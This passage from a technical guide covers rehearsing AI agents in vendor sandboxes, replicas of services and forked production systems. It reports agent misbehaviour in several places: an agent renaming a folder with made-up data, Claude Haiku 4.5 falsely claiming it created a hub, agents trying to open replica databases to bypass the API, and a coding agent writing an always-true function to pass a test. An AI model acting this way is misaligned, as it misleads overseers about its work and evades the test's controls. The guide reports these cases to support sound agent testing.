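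The practical solution is a script that creates every record the test needs. The tester runs it after each wipe and checks the record counts before starting the agent. Wiping a Full sandbox would delete the copied production data that makes it useful, so there the script can add a new batch of invented customers and invoices for each run instead.

### Email, automations and time

Vendors restrict email from sandboxes to protect customers from test messages. These restrictions also prevent testers from observing the reminders an agent sends, but lifting them can be dangerous. When Salesforce creates a sandbox, it adds ".invalid" to the email addresses of the company's own users but doesn't change those of customers and other contacts. If a tester copies the 28 overdue customers into a sandbox and then allows all email, the agent's reminders will go to those customers. Salesforce recommends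 replacing contacts' addresses with testers' addresses before allowing all email.

Testers cannot turn on some automations in a sandbox. Salesforce disables case escalation, which passes on support cases that staff have left unresolved, and warnings about expiring contracts, because both send email automatically. If an agent left a case open too long, the case would escalate in the live account but not in the sandbox, so comparing records before and after the test would not reveal the problem.

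ServiceNow's standard cleanup scripts disable email in a clone and reset scheduled jobs so they are ready to run again. None of the example scripts in *Definitions* blocks calls to other companies' systems. Before starting an agent in a clone, the tester should find out which jobs and workflows make such calls and redirect the calls to test addresses.

Stripe has the best solution to the problem of timers. Testers of its billing service can move time forward in a sandbox, which makes subscriptions change state and triggers webhooks that would normally be sent weeks later. They can then see within minutes what follows from an agent's change to a subscription that renews next month. But time moves only inside Stripe. If the company's customer database flags late customers by comparing due dates with today's date, it will still use the real date.

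Stripe accounts may also have an older "test mode", which shares some settings with the live account, so changing a setting in test mode can change it in live mode too. An agent that operates the Stripe website should therefore use one of the newer sandboxes, which isolate their settings completely.

A test run should have no access to live keys. For programs that use Stripe's API, the key alone determines whether a request reaches a sandbox or the live account, regardless of what the tester's screen shows. According to tianpan.co, many companies have only one set of credentials for each agent tool, so every test runs on a live account.

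### Limits, errors and versions

tianpan.co claims that Intuit admits to differences between QuickBooks sandboxes and live accounts in webhooks, error codes and rate limits. The page it cites, Intuit's *QuickBooks Payments API Sandbox FAQ*, contains no such statement. Intuit's *API call limits and throttles* lists the same request limits for both, 500 a minute for each company and ten a second for each company and app. The sandbox differs only in its cap of 40 emails a day. If an agent sends all 12 voids within one second, it exceeds the limit in the sandbox just as it would in the live account, and the test shows whether it waits before retrying.

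Webhooks work in the sandbox too. Northard's team created dummy transactions there and checked that their program received the right notifications. According to Intuit's *Configure webhooks*, the tester only has to authorize the connection to the sandbox company first.

The claim is partly true, because the two environments have differed for limited periods. Apideck's *Intuit Enterprise Suite*, a guide by a company that connects business software, reports that a limit on batch requests took effect in the sandbox on 15 August 2025 but in live accounts only on 31 October. During those 11 weeks, an agent could have hit a limit in the sandbox that didn't yet exist in the live service. The guide also reports that the sandbox's limit of ten requests a second dates from September 2025 and matches the live one, which suggests that the two had differed before. When Intuit introduced a new webhook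 format, developers could switch to it separately in each environment until May 2026.

New features can also reach the sandbox late. Intuit's *Environment for API testing* (2024) told developers to test some new APIs in production because the sandbox didn't have them yet. Appearance also matters for agents that work through the screen. In *QBO Sandbox UI is different from Production UI*, a QuickBooks user, Ohgreatone01, reported that invoices and the side menu looked different in the sandbox. An agent might learn to click on something that doesn't exist in the live version.

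A sandbox's error codes may not match those of the live service. A tester can check by provoking the errors that matter and comparing the responses with errors in the live account's logs. For Stripe, the comparison should include rate limits. Stripe describes these as consistent between its old and new sandboxes, but that doesn't establish whether they match live mode.

### Whether Gmail has a sandbox

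tianpan.co also states that Gmail has no sandbox at all. Sanooei, in *Gmail API Sandbox*, a guide from the email software company Nylas, agrees that every request to the Gmail API acts on a real mailbox and that every message goes to a real recipient. Google (2026) lists a single base address for the API, whereas Intuit's *Create and test with a sandbox company* gives a separate address for test requests. The single address is weak evidence by itself, since the key can make the same distinction, as it does at Stripe.

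The claim is right about the API, but paying customers have another option. Google's terms, which the reseller Insight publishes, offer Google Workspace customers a free development domain, a separate set of accounts for development and testing only. It comes without service guarantees, and Google can withdraw it with 30 days' notice. A reply to Bladerunner in *Is there a free workplace account for developers?* advises customers to ask Google's sales staff for one. Google's *Prerequisites* describes a similar offer for developers of classroom software, a demo domain that represents a fictional school, in which the developer creates the teachers and students.

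A development domain keeps the agent away from employees' real mailboxes, but it doesn't intercept outgoing mail. If the agent sends an email to a customer's real address from a test account, the customer receives it.

The danger also depends on the agent's tools. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists nine tools for searching, reading, labelling and drafting mail, and none for sending it. An agent with only these tools can clutter a mailbox with drafts and wrong labels but can't email anybody, unlike an agent that uses the ordinary Gmail API with permission to send.

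Sanooei compares several ways to test sending. A fake inbox accepts every message and delivers none, but it doesn't reproduce Gmail's spam filtering or the way Gmail groups messages into conversations. Amazon's email service starts every new customer in a sandbox that delivers only to addresses the customer has verified or to a simulated mailbox. The sandbox has a limit of 200 messages a day, enough for seven complete runs of 28 reminders. It can't receive or search mail, so the agent would still need a test mailbox for reading.

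### Synthetic tenants

When a vendor offers no suitable sandbox, a company can build a synthetic tenant, which is a real account that it owns and fills with invented but realistic records. The account runs the vendor's live code, so it behaves like the real service, and anything sent out of it has real effects. According to tianpan.co, such tenants are rare because they are expensive to build and maintain.

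Most of the work in setting up a test account is creating the records. An account without them hides most failures. It has no payment in progress to block a void, no credit to restore and no second customer with a similar name, so nearly every request takes the simplest path through the vendor's code and succeeds.

The number of records in the test environment also matters. QuickBooks returns at most 1,000 records per query, so a program has to make further requests to get the rest. The American sample company has only 141 transactions, so an agent that never requests a second page will still find every invoice. In a live account with 3,000 invoices, the same agent would miss two thirds of them and report that it had finished.

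Gmail makes it fairly easy to load a test mailbox. Apidog's *Gmail API*, which reprints Google's descriptions, lists an "import" request that places a message in a mailbox without sending it. The tester writes the whole message, including its headers, so the sender can be an invented customer and the date can be months in the past. *SpecOps* lacked this option and could only send new mail from a fixed domain. But imported messages don't trigger the user's filters or forwarding rules, so a message that should trigger one has to arrive as real mail.

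A vendor may also mistake the tests for abuse. Lade reported in *Google workspace sandbox environment* that Google kept suspending new test users because the team's scripts added and deleted users so often. Keeping the same users and replacing only their messages is safer.

### Rehearsing the invoice job

Suppose the company in the example uses QuickBooks for accounting and Gmail for reminders. The QuickBooks sandbox copies nothing from the live account, and Intuit doesn't support importing or exporting data in the sandbox. The tester can still read the 40 overdue invoices from the live account through the API and create equivalents in the sandbox, with invented customer names. An administrator then has to recreate any relevant rules by hand. Intuit's FAQ lists no way to advance the sandbox's clock, so the tester gives the invoices due dates in the past.

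Faithful copies of the 40 invoices aren't enough, because they may not include the cases that cause trouble. The tester should add records like these, each with a particular mistake in mind:

| Added record | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Two invoices for the same amount but different months | The agent voids a valid invoice as a duplicate |
| A duplicate with a linked payment | The agent removes the payment in order to void the invoice |
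| Two customers with nearly the same name | A reminder goes to the wrong company |
| An email from a customer who paid last week | The agent sends a reminder without reading it |
| More than 1,000 other invoices | The agent reads only the first page of results |

For the reminders, the tester gives each of the 28 customers a different address in a development domain. With one shared address, the tester could not tell whether the agent had matched each customer with the right message. The domain should also hold the customers' earlier emails, which the tester can import.

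If the agent sent its reminders through QuickBooks instead, the first run would use 28 of the 40 emails a sandbox can send each day, and a second run that day would fail at the 13th reminder. The tester would have to limit the test to one full run a day or spread the runs over several of the ten sandboxes Intuit allows.

Before the first run, the tester also has to redirect the webhooks from the QuickBooks sandbox to a test copy of the customer database. If they still reach the live database, voiding an invoice in the sandbox could change a real customer's record or alert a salesperson about an invoice that doesn't exist.

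## Building a replica of a service

A replica often gives testers more control than a vendor's sandbox. They can reset it in seconds, run many copies at once and make it return any error on demand, and no messages leave it. This is useful for testing with the Gmail API, which has no sandbox, or Salesforce, whose full sandboxes can be refreshed only once every 29 days. But a replica doesn't run the vendor's code, so its builder has to discover and program every behaviour that matters for the test.

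Developers imitated services for testing long before agents existed. *From Network Traces to System Responses* (2015) describes writing such imitations by hand as slow and error-prone, and presents a way to derive responses automatically from recorded network traffic. Under the standard in *Enterprise Software Service Emulation* (2016), an imitation is accurate enough if testers can carry out their planned scenarios. That standard suits an ordinary program, but an agent may send requests that no planned scenario includes.

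### The procedure

For the invoice agent, the builder would go through six steps.

1. Choose the requests. The agent needs to list and read invoices, look up payments and customers, void an invoice, search mail and send a message. Logs of earlier runs show what else it tends to ask for.
2. Model the records as tables. Pysklo and colleagues create one table for each type of record in the published API specification, so every write adds, changes or deletes rows. Specifications may not describe timers and queues, and the builder has to add tables for any that matter.
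3. Implement the requests. Each one gets a function that checks the arguments, changes the tables and returns a reply in the documented format. In Pysklo and colleagues' replica of Slack, a request for a new channel adds a row to the table of channels, adds the creator to the table of members and returns the channel.
4. Capture real exchanges. The builder sends requests to an account on the real service and saves each request with its reply. These pairs, often called golden fixtures, serve as an answer key. They should include failures, such as an attempt to void a paid invoice. Captured writes have real effects, so the builder should use a test account and send mail only to addresses the builder owns.
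5. Test conformance. The builder puts the replica in the state the real account was in, sends the same request and compares the replies. After a write, the builder also reads the affected records back from both systems, because the reply may not mention every side effect.
6. Repeat the capture and the tests whenever the vendor changes the service.

The comparison in step 5 has to ignore some values, since two systems will never produce the same identifiers and timestamps. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), which compares two versions of a banking system in this way, warns that such a comparison misses any defect confined to the ignored values. If the invoice agent's tester ignored all dates, for instance, the comparison would miss a wrong due date. The tester can reduce this risk by ignoring only values that the service generates itself, such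 as a record's creation time.

### How ClawsBench validated five replicas

Li and colleagues followed a similar procedure for the five replicas in *ClawsBench*. They recorded exchanges with real accounts, compared the replicas' replies at every level of nesting, wrote automated conformance tests and kept a list of which methods they had covered. (A method here is one operation of the API.)

| Service | Methods implemented | Recorded exchanges | Conformance tests | Documented quirks |
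|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Google Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Google Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Google Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

The replicas cover about three quarters of all the methods, but only a little over half of Slack's. Even where a replica covers every method, the builders could not compare each one with a real reply. Gmail has 33 recorded exchanges for 62 methods, so at least 29 methods have no real reply to compare with, and Calendar has at least seven such methods. The automated tests also compare only the shape of replies, meaning which fields they contain and what types of value, so a reply with the right fields but a wrong amount could pass.

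The quirks are surprising behaviours of the real APIs that the team found during the comparison. Google Docs has the most quirks but only three methods, so the number of methods is a poor guide to how hard a service is to copy. Quirks can cause agents to fail. For example, Box, a file-storage service, responds to a download request with a redirect to another address. In Pysklo and colleagues' experiments, one agent used a command that didn't follow redirects, so it received an empty file each time. After 15 steps it gave up and renamed a folder using made-up data. A simpler replica that returned the file directly would have hidden this failure.

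Li and colleagues captured or refreshed all the recordings between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of their experiments. A replica imitates the service as it was on the day of the recording, so a replica of Box built in June 2025 would lack Hubs, a set of operations Box introduced that July. Li and colleagues can repeat the capture and the comparison with a single command. A tester with a similar set-up could do the same before each important rehearsal to see which tests have begun to fail.

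The five replicas leave out rate limits, delays and simultaneous access by several users. Replicas often omit rate limits and delays. The banking study used moto, an imitation of Amazon's cloud services that also lacks both. An agent that sends 28 reminders at once will succeed on such a replica, even if the live service would have refused some of them.

A replica can also contain signs that it isn't real. The replicas in *ClawsBench* displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", and GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs after reading it. In a different agent program, the model saw the same warning and continued. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions in the main comparison, at 7%, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to its refusals. So a flaw in a replica can make an agent look safer than it is. Some agents also tried to open the replicas' databases directly, which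 would have let them bypass the API. None succeeded in 7,224 runs, because the builders had blocked access to the files.

### Three kinds of bug

Li and colleagues fixed 11 classes of bug in their replicas and ranked them by frequency. The three below, illustrated with the invoice agent, show how differently such bugs can affect a test.

The most common error was that the replica returned the whole record after a write, while the real service returned only a few fields. As a result, a safeguard can work in testing but fail on the live service. Suppose the agent sends a reminder and then checks the recipient's address in the reply. The check works on the replica because the reply includes the address. The live service might return only the message's identifier, so the agent would have to look up the message or continue without checking.

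The next most common error concerns empty fields. The real service left out any field that had no value, while the replica included it with the value "null". A person would hardly notice the difference, but it might break a program. If the agent writes a script that treats any invoice with a "payment" field as paid, the script will work on the live service. On the replica every invoice has that field, so the script will treat all 40 invoices as paid and send no reminders. The tester would then look for the fault in the agent, although the replica caused it.

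A write with the wrong side effects, which ranked tenth, is the most serious of the three for a rehearsal. Chargebee restores promotional credits when someone voids an invoice. A replica that only changed the invoice's status to "void" would give a plausible reply, but the customer's balance would be wrong, and so would any later decision that depends on it. This class may rank low partly because it is harder to find. A builder can see a missing field in a single reply, but notices a missing side effect only by reading the right record afterwards.

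Two known differences from Google's services remain. The Calendar replica always includes certain details about an event's creator and organizer that Google sometimes leaves out, and the Docs replica handles comments and permissions at a different address from Google's. Li and colleagues accept the Calendar difference because none of their scoring depends on it. That may not be enough for a tester who wants to predict what an agent will do, since the agent might read those details.

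### When the agent leaves the expected set

Pysklo and colleagues require a replica to match the real service only for the requests that their tasks use, the set R* introduced earlier. They could keep this set small because they chose the operations before the tasks. They drew operations at random from 108 that their replicas supported, then had language models write a task that needed those operations. Every task was therefore solvable within the set. A company rehearsing a real job has to start with the job and guess which requests the agent will make.

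The criterion is also stricter than the checks behind it, because it requires identical results for each request in every possible state. To test this, Pysklo and colleagues sent the same calls to the replicas and the real services and compared the structure of the replies, including field names, types, page format and error codes. They also had a language model send faulty requests to the real services to find undocumented errors, which they then reproduced in the replicas. These checks are sensible but cover a limited number of requests and states.

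An agent can ask for an operation that the replica doesn't have. In one run on a replica of Linear, a project-management service, an agent requested "issueStates", which doesn't exist. The replica returned the suggestion "workflowStates", and the agent corrected itself. The replica uses Linear's public schema, which lists the valid names. If it had returned only "not found", the agent might have concluded that it couldn't read the states at all.

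An agent can also use a supported operation in an unexpected way, which is harder to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub in Box and add some files to it, without any documentation. It instead tried to put the files into a "collection" using the ordinary request for updating a file, and received a reply in which every field was null. It then reported that it had created the hub and added eight files. The replica supports updating files, so a coverage count would not reveal this problem. If the live service returns a clear error for the same request, an agent might try another approach, and the test would have shown a failure that doesn't occur in production.

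Agents make fewer calls to wrong or non-existent operations when they have the service's documentation. With the specification available, only 0.5% of runs included such a call, though none of those runs succeeded. The tasks were designed around supported operations, so the rate may be higher in open-ended work. As recommended earlier, the replica should record every request it doesn't support and stop the run. It should do the same for unusual arguments. For each operation, the builder can list the arguments that the conformance tests have covered and flag any others for review.

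### Having a model write the replica

Language models can now do most of the slow work of writing a replica's dozens of functions. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built replicas of 12 services this way, including Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark. People first wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on the real service with test accounts. A model then altered these calls to make them invalid, by using the wrong type of value, leaving out a required field, exceeding a limit or combining contradictory arguments. The team ran the altered calls too, and a second model checked that the replies were proper error messages.

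Finally, a model received the tool's description and the recorded exchanges and wrote a Python program that behaves like the tool. The program stores its data, so the agent can later find an event it created. It also checks conditions, such as whether a calendar exists before adding an event to it. Unlike a tool simulator, the finished program runs without a language model.

Wang and colleagues tested the replica on 50 real exchanges with Lark's 14 tools. Before each call they reconstructed the state of the real account, so that a missing record couldn't cause a false mismatch. They also tested a version that relied on the documentation alone.

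| | Written from recorded calls | Written from documentation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Invalid calls rejected | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement with Lark | 94% | 58% |

The version based on documentation did little better than chance and rejected more than half the valid calls. This weakens, at least for Lark, Pysklo and colleagues' claim that everything needed for a replica is public, though their procedure also includes comparing the replica with the real service.

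The 94% measures only how often the replica and Lark agreed on success or failure, and a reply can correctly indicate success but still contain wrong details. The replica's replies did resemble Lark's much more closely than the baseline's did, scoring 0.87 against 0.32 on METEOR, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 1. The sample is also small, and three errors in 50 calls are compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 16%. Anyone repeating the test should use calls that the model didn't see when it wrote the program, because otherwise the program could pass by returning stored replies.

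### How small errors add up

Even a much lower error rate can spoil a long test. If a replica answers each call wrongly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and 20 calls, this gives 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The invoice agent makes 40 writes and might make 30 reads, so the table includes a run of 70 calls.

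| Calls answered wrongly | 20-call run | 70-call run | 200-call run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 6% (as in the Lark test) | 71% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

To keep the chance of at least one wrong answer in a 200-call run below 5%, the replica would have to answer wrongly no more than about once in 3,900 calls. A builder who tries n randomly chosen requests and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. 328 tests without an error would therefore support a rate below about 0.9%, while a rate of one in 3,900 would require nearly 12,000. This rule assumes that the builder draws the test requests from those the agent really makes, but most builders write a few tests for each method instead.

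Errors are rarely independent, because a replica usually produces the same error each time it receives the same request in the same state. Suppose all the errors occur in one operation that only 5% of runs use, and each of those runs calls it in four of its 20 calls. The overall error rate is still 1%, but only 5% of runs contain an error, instead of the 18% expected if errors were independent. If every run starts with the faulty request, every run is affected. Repeating the test won't reveal such an error, since the replica will give the same wrong answer.

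Some of a replica's wrong answers don't change what the agent does. An extra field may be harmless, but a false "ok" after a failed void can mislead the agent for the rest of the run. The builder should focus most of the testing on requests the agent makes often and on writes whose results it relies on later. After a run, the tester can also check the few exchanges that decided the outcome against the real service or its sandbox.

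### StrongDM's clones

StrongDM makes the strongest claim about how easy replicas have become to build. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, writes that a faithful clone of a major business application was always possible but "never economically feasible", and that building one is now routine. The company uses its six clones to test software that manages employees' access to other systems. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour on them without hitting rate limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on the live services.

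In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a software developer, reports visiting the three-person team in October 2025, when it had been working together for three months, and seeing working demonstrations of the clones. As Willison understood the method, the team gave a coding agent a service's complete public API documentation and had it write an imitation of the service as a single program. Jay Taylor, who created the clones, added that the team wanted popular client libraries, the ready-made packages developers use to connect to a service, to work with the clone exactly as they do with the original.

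A client library is a good target for a replica because it already specifies the format of replies in detail. But it includes little about the rules behind them. A library for an accounting service, for example, will accept a reply that an invoice is void whether or not the service has restored the customer's credits.

The evidence supports the claim about speed. A very small team built several usable clones in a few months, before the release of the late 2025 models that Willison credits with making coding agents much more reliable. The evidence on fidelity is much weaker. StrongDM reports that it compares the clones with the live services until it stops finding differences, but a team would also reach that point sooner by searching less thoroughly, and StrongDM gives no error rates and no count of the methods covered. Willison describes the Slack clone as covering a subset of Slack. Running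 thousands of scenarios on a clone doesn't show how closely it matches the real service, because that requires comparing the two.

The cost is also unclear. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. At that rate, the three engineers would have spent $180,000 in their first three months, though this would have covered all their work, not only the clones. Willison finds the approach far less interesting at that price. The word "routine" may therefore be accurate for a well-funded software company but premature for a firm that wants to rehearse one job.

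StrongDM also forbids people from writing or reviewing code, so the quality of its clones depends entirely on automated checks. McCarthy reports that the team's coding agent took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent that builds a replica could likewise store the recorded replies and return them on request. For this reason, StrongDM often keeps its test scenarios outside the code. The builder of a replica can similarly hide some of the recordings from the coding agent until the final check.

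### Buying a replica

AI companies are the main buyers of replicas, which they use to train agents by trial and error. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the AI industry, reports that imitation websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, and one of them put the price of a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as deals that let the supplier sell to others.

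A high price doesn't guarantee quality. One researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". (To vibe code is to have a model write a program with little or no checking.) A replica made for training may also be poorly suited to a rehearsal, because training requires many varied tasks on a typical account, while the company in the example needs its own approval rules and forty invoices.

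Ready-made replicas for testing are a newer product. YesPress' *Arga Labs Built the Rehearsal Room for AI Agents* (2026), a promotional profile, reports that Arga Labs has replicas of 17 services and about $40,000 in monthly revenue. The revenue shows that some companies will pay for such replicas, but not that the replicas are accurate. Before buying one, a company should ask for the list of supported methods, the date of the last comparison with the real service, and the known differences. Li and colleagues publish the comparison dates, the known differences, and the number of methods covered for their replicas, so a company can reasonably expect similar details from a supplier.

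### Legal limits on cloning

A builder may face legal claims over how a replica looks, how it works, or how the builder learned to imitate the original. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a dispute over appearance. The start-up AGI had built an almost perfect copy of United Airlines' website, including the name and logo. United's lawyers sent a takedown notice for breach of copyright. AGI's founder, Div Garg, removed the logo, renamed the site "Fly Unified" and said he wasn't worried about further legal action.

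Changing the name resolved little of the legal question. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in The Star, thinks training AI on such copies could infringe copyright, but that courts may eventually allow it. An API replica built for private use carries less copyright risk because it doesn't need the original's pages, images or logo.

Contracts may be a greater obstacle for companies that are customers of the service. For instance, Salesforce's restrictions on copying, reverse engineering or monitoring its services could cover recording hundreds of exchanges to imitate them. Pysklo and colleagues conclude that they may build replicas because the API specifications they used have open licences (MIT for Slack and Linear, Apache 2.0 for Box and Google Calendar). These licences allow people to reuse and adapt the specifications, but they don't obviously release a customer from separate promises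 about how it will use the live service.

A builder should therefore read the vendor's terms on copying, reverse engineering and automated access before recording anything, and ask the vendor for permission if the terms are unclear. If the terms allow recording only in the vendor's sandbox, the builder can still use the sandbox to produce the answer key, but the replica will also reproduce the sandbox's differences from the live service.

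## Copying production systems you run

A company that runs a system itself has the code, configuration and data that outsiders lack, so it can fork the system and let the agent act on the fork. In the invoice example, the company can do this with its customer database.

The simplest fork is a backup restored onto a second server. For a large system this is slow and doubles the storage. Most newer methods use copy-on-write instead. The fork starts out sharing all its data with the original, and the storage system copies a piece of data only when one of the two changes it. If the original takes up B gigabytes and fork i comes to differ from it by dᵢ gigabytes, the original and n forks together need about

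B + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

gigabytes, instead of (n + 1)B.

| Kind of fork | What it copies | What it shares with the live system | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database branch | All tables as they stood at one moment | Unchanged data | Queues, caches and files outside the database |
| Machine snapshot | One machine's files, memory and running programs | Unchanged files and memory, in the newer systems | Connections to other machines, and whatever those machines hold |
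| Duplicate cluster | The configuration of all services | Nothing | Stored data, unless the company copies it separately; real traffic |
| Virtual cluster | The configuration of all services | The physical machines | The same, plus protection from each other's load |
| Partial redeployment | Only the services that changed | All other services, often including the live database | Isolation |

### Database branches

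A branch is a fork of a database, and *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to make one. Xata and TigerData copy blocks of storage beneath the database, which runs as if it had the blocks to itself. Neon keeps a log of every change, and a new branch marks a point in the log and shares everything before it. Dolt stores its data as a tree, so a branch is a pointer to the top of the tree, and a write copies only the path down to the changed record. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a database that runs inside a web browser and uses a simpler method, in which a branch is a timestamp in the log of versions.

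A rehearsal needs very little extra storage. These block-copying systems use blocks of 4 to 64 kilobytes. If the agent's 40 writes change 40 customer records in 40 different blocks, the branch needs at most about 2.6 megabytes for those blocks, plus some for indexes and logs, however large the database is.

Speed varies more. Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch, mainly because it starts a separate server for each one. But Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. No system completed all five benchmark workloads within two hours. In a search that required 1,000 steps, Neon finished 33 and Dolt finished 170. Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 active branches at a time.

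These failures matter less for a rehearsal than for the agents the benchmark imitates, which explore hundreds of alternatives at once. The workload closest to a rehearsal creates one branch at a time, makes 50 changes, checks the result and deletes the branch. Five of the six set-ups completed it, and the sixth failed because Xata had disabled the testers' access. But heavier use is already common. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often.

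A tester should also check how a branch affects the live database. PostgreSQL 18, a widely used open-source database, can clone a database almost instantly on a suitable file system, but it has to close all connections to the original during the cloning. The company would have to interrupt work in its customer database or clone a restored backup. In Dolt, all branches run on one server, and total reading speed stopped rising at four branches, so a heavy test on the live server could slow down real users.

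A branch leaves out whatever the company stores outside the database. Suppose the customer database has just placed an alert for a salesperson in a separate message queue. The branch may record that the alert exists, but the message is missing and nobody in the test will receive it. A new branch may also answer its first queries slowly because nothing is in its cache yet. An agent that gives up after a short wait could fail on the branch but succeed on the live database.

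### Snapshots of whole machines

Branching only the database can also leave programs that were using it with outdated information. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has loaded a database's structure into a Python program and wants to try a different structure. If the agent branches only the database, the program still has the old structure in memory. If it branches only the program, both copies of the program write to the same database, so one experiment affects the other.

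A machine snapshot avoids the first problem by saving files, memory and running programs together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that these have to match because a running program may otherwise have in memory file contents that no longer exist, or continue with files that have changed since it was saved. The paper also measures how long several methods take to save and restore a coding agent's environment.

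| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat all earlier actions | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (snapshot of a virtual machine) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B (snapshot of a virtual machine) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what changed since the previous snapshot. In the tests, the agent's average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. Even the slower methods are quick enough for a rehearsal. E2B, for example, would take less than four seconds to restore the starting state eight times.

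Programs that hold a lot of data in memory benefit most from copy-on-write. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forks a running container, a program packaged with the files it needs. In a test with chip-design software, this cut the time to clone a session from 86.5 seconds to about one second, and parallel copies used 31% to 72% less memory. The method needs no administrator rights on the host machine, which helps testers who work on shared computers.

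The copied parts must also match when a system spans several machines. If the tester copies the customer database at 9:00:00 and the message queue at 9:00:05, the queue may contain an alert about a change that the copied database doesn't have. If the tester copies the queue first, an alert sent between the two copies is missing from the copied queue, and the copied database doesn't list it as unfinished work. The tester can prevent both problems by pausing writes for the few seconds it takes to make both copies.

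A snapshot of one machine cannot include the other systems it connects to. DeltaBox, for instance, keeps an agent's connections to its language model in a separate program outside the snapshot. A connection to a live database is more dangerous, because a copied program that still has the database's address and password can reconnect and continue working on it.

### Clusters and partial copies

Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, a program that starts containers across a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts them when they fail. A company can duplicate a cluster by applying its configuration files to a second group of machines. This reproduces the services but not their data, so the duplicate also needs branches or copies of the databases. The duplicate will also lack any settings that were changed by hand but never added to the files. The company pays for the extra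 machines while the duplicate runs.

A virtual cluster costs less. It has its own copy of the software that stores the configuration and decides what should run, but its containers run on the live cluster's machines. An agent can delete a service in the virtual cluster without affecting the live service. But if the agent starts a thousand containers by mistake, live services may slow down unless the company has set limits.

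For small tests, a whole cluster fits on one virtual machine. *NetArena* (2025) used such a cluster to test whether agents could find and repair network faults the testers had introduced. It says the set-up "fully replicates the behavior" of a real cluster. That may be true of the commands an agent sends and the replies it gets, but the cluster can't show what happens when one of several physical machines fails, or when a cloud provider refuses to supply another.

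Partial redeployment copies even less, because the developer starts only the services that have changed. Test requests carry a tag, and a router sends each tagged request to the new version of a service if there is one and to the live version otherwise. In a system of 200 services, a developer may need to start just one, which is quick and takes little computing power.

This method suits a developer who has written new code. But when a company tests an agent's actions, the services are usually unchanged and only the actions are new, so there is nothing to redeploy and every action would reach a live service. The method works for agents only if their writes go to a temporary database, like the one Arga Labs offers.

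### Two copies of production networks

Some of the best measurements of large copies come from computer networks, whose operators test changes on emulated devices before making them. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system at Microsoft, and *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later one at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Crescent runs the switch makers' own software in containers and loads the live network's configurations into it.

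Each emulated switch needs between 1 and 16 gigabytes of memory, so copying the whole network would be very expensive. The ByteDance team used past incidents to decide what to leave out. About a third of the incidents came from changes to the network, and over 90% of those incidents happened on core devices, which connect data centres with each other and with the outside world. Crescent therefore copies all the core devices and a sample of the others, which have standardized configurations. The copied devices make up less than 2% of the network but still number in the thousands. CrystalNet's rule for choosing devices would have missed about 60% of the incidents.

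In one of these incidents, an operator switched off a group of connections on a switch and later switched them on again. The vendor's software deleted some lines of the configuration when the connections were switched off and didn't restore them when they were switched back on. As a result, one route looked shorter than the others, all the traffic took it, and the link became severely congested. An agent that made the same two changes would have caused the same congestion. On a copy that runs the vendor's software, a tester can find the problem by comparing the routes before and after the changes. About 30% of the incidents caused by changes involved quirks of a particular vendor's software, most of them poorly documented.

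Crescent keeps several copies running and attaches the devices that a planned change affects, which is about 30 times faster than building a new copy. The emulated network then settles within ten seconds, and the automatic checks take about a minute. Incidents per thousand changes fell steadily after ByteDance introduced Crescent in 2020, and fell further after the company made tests compulsory for critical changes in 2022. ByteDance may have improved other practices in those years, so the decline may not be entirely due to Crescent.

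The copy still can't reveal hardware faults or errors in the separate programs that manage the network. It also carries no real traffic, so it can't reveal congestion or delays under load, except where a change in routes indicates them.

Google has tested a similar approach on a smaller scale. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a replica of 30 devices from Google's multi-vendor network and fed it millions of recorded routes. The replica took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three minutes to settle. In a separate test, they ran 1,000 emulated devices on 17 machines. They point out that the result can depend on the order in which messages arrive, so a single run shows only one possible outcome.

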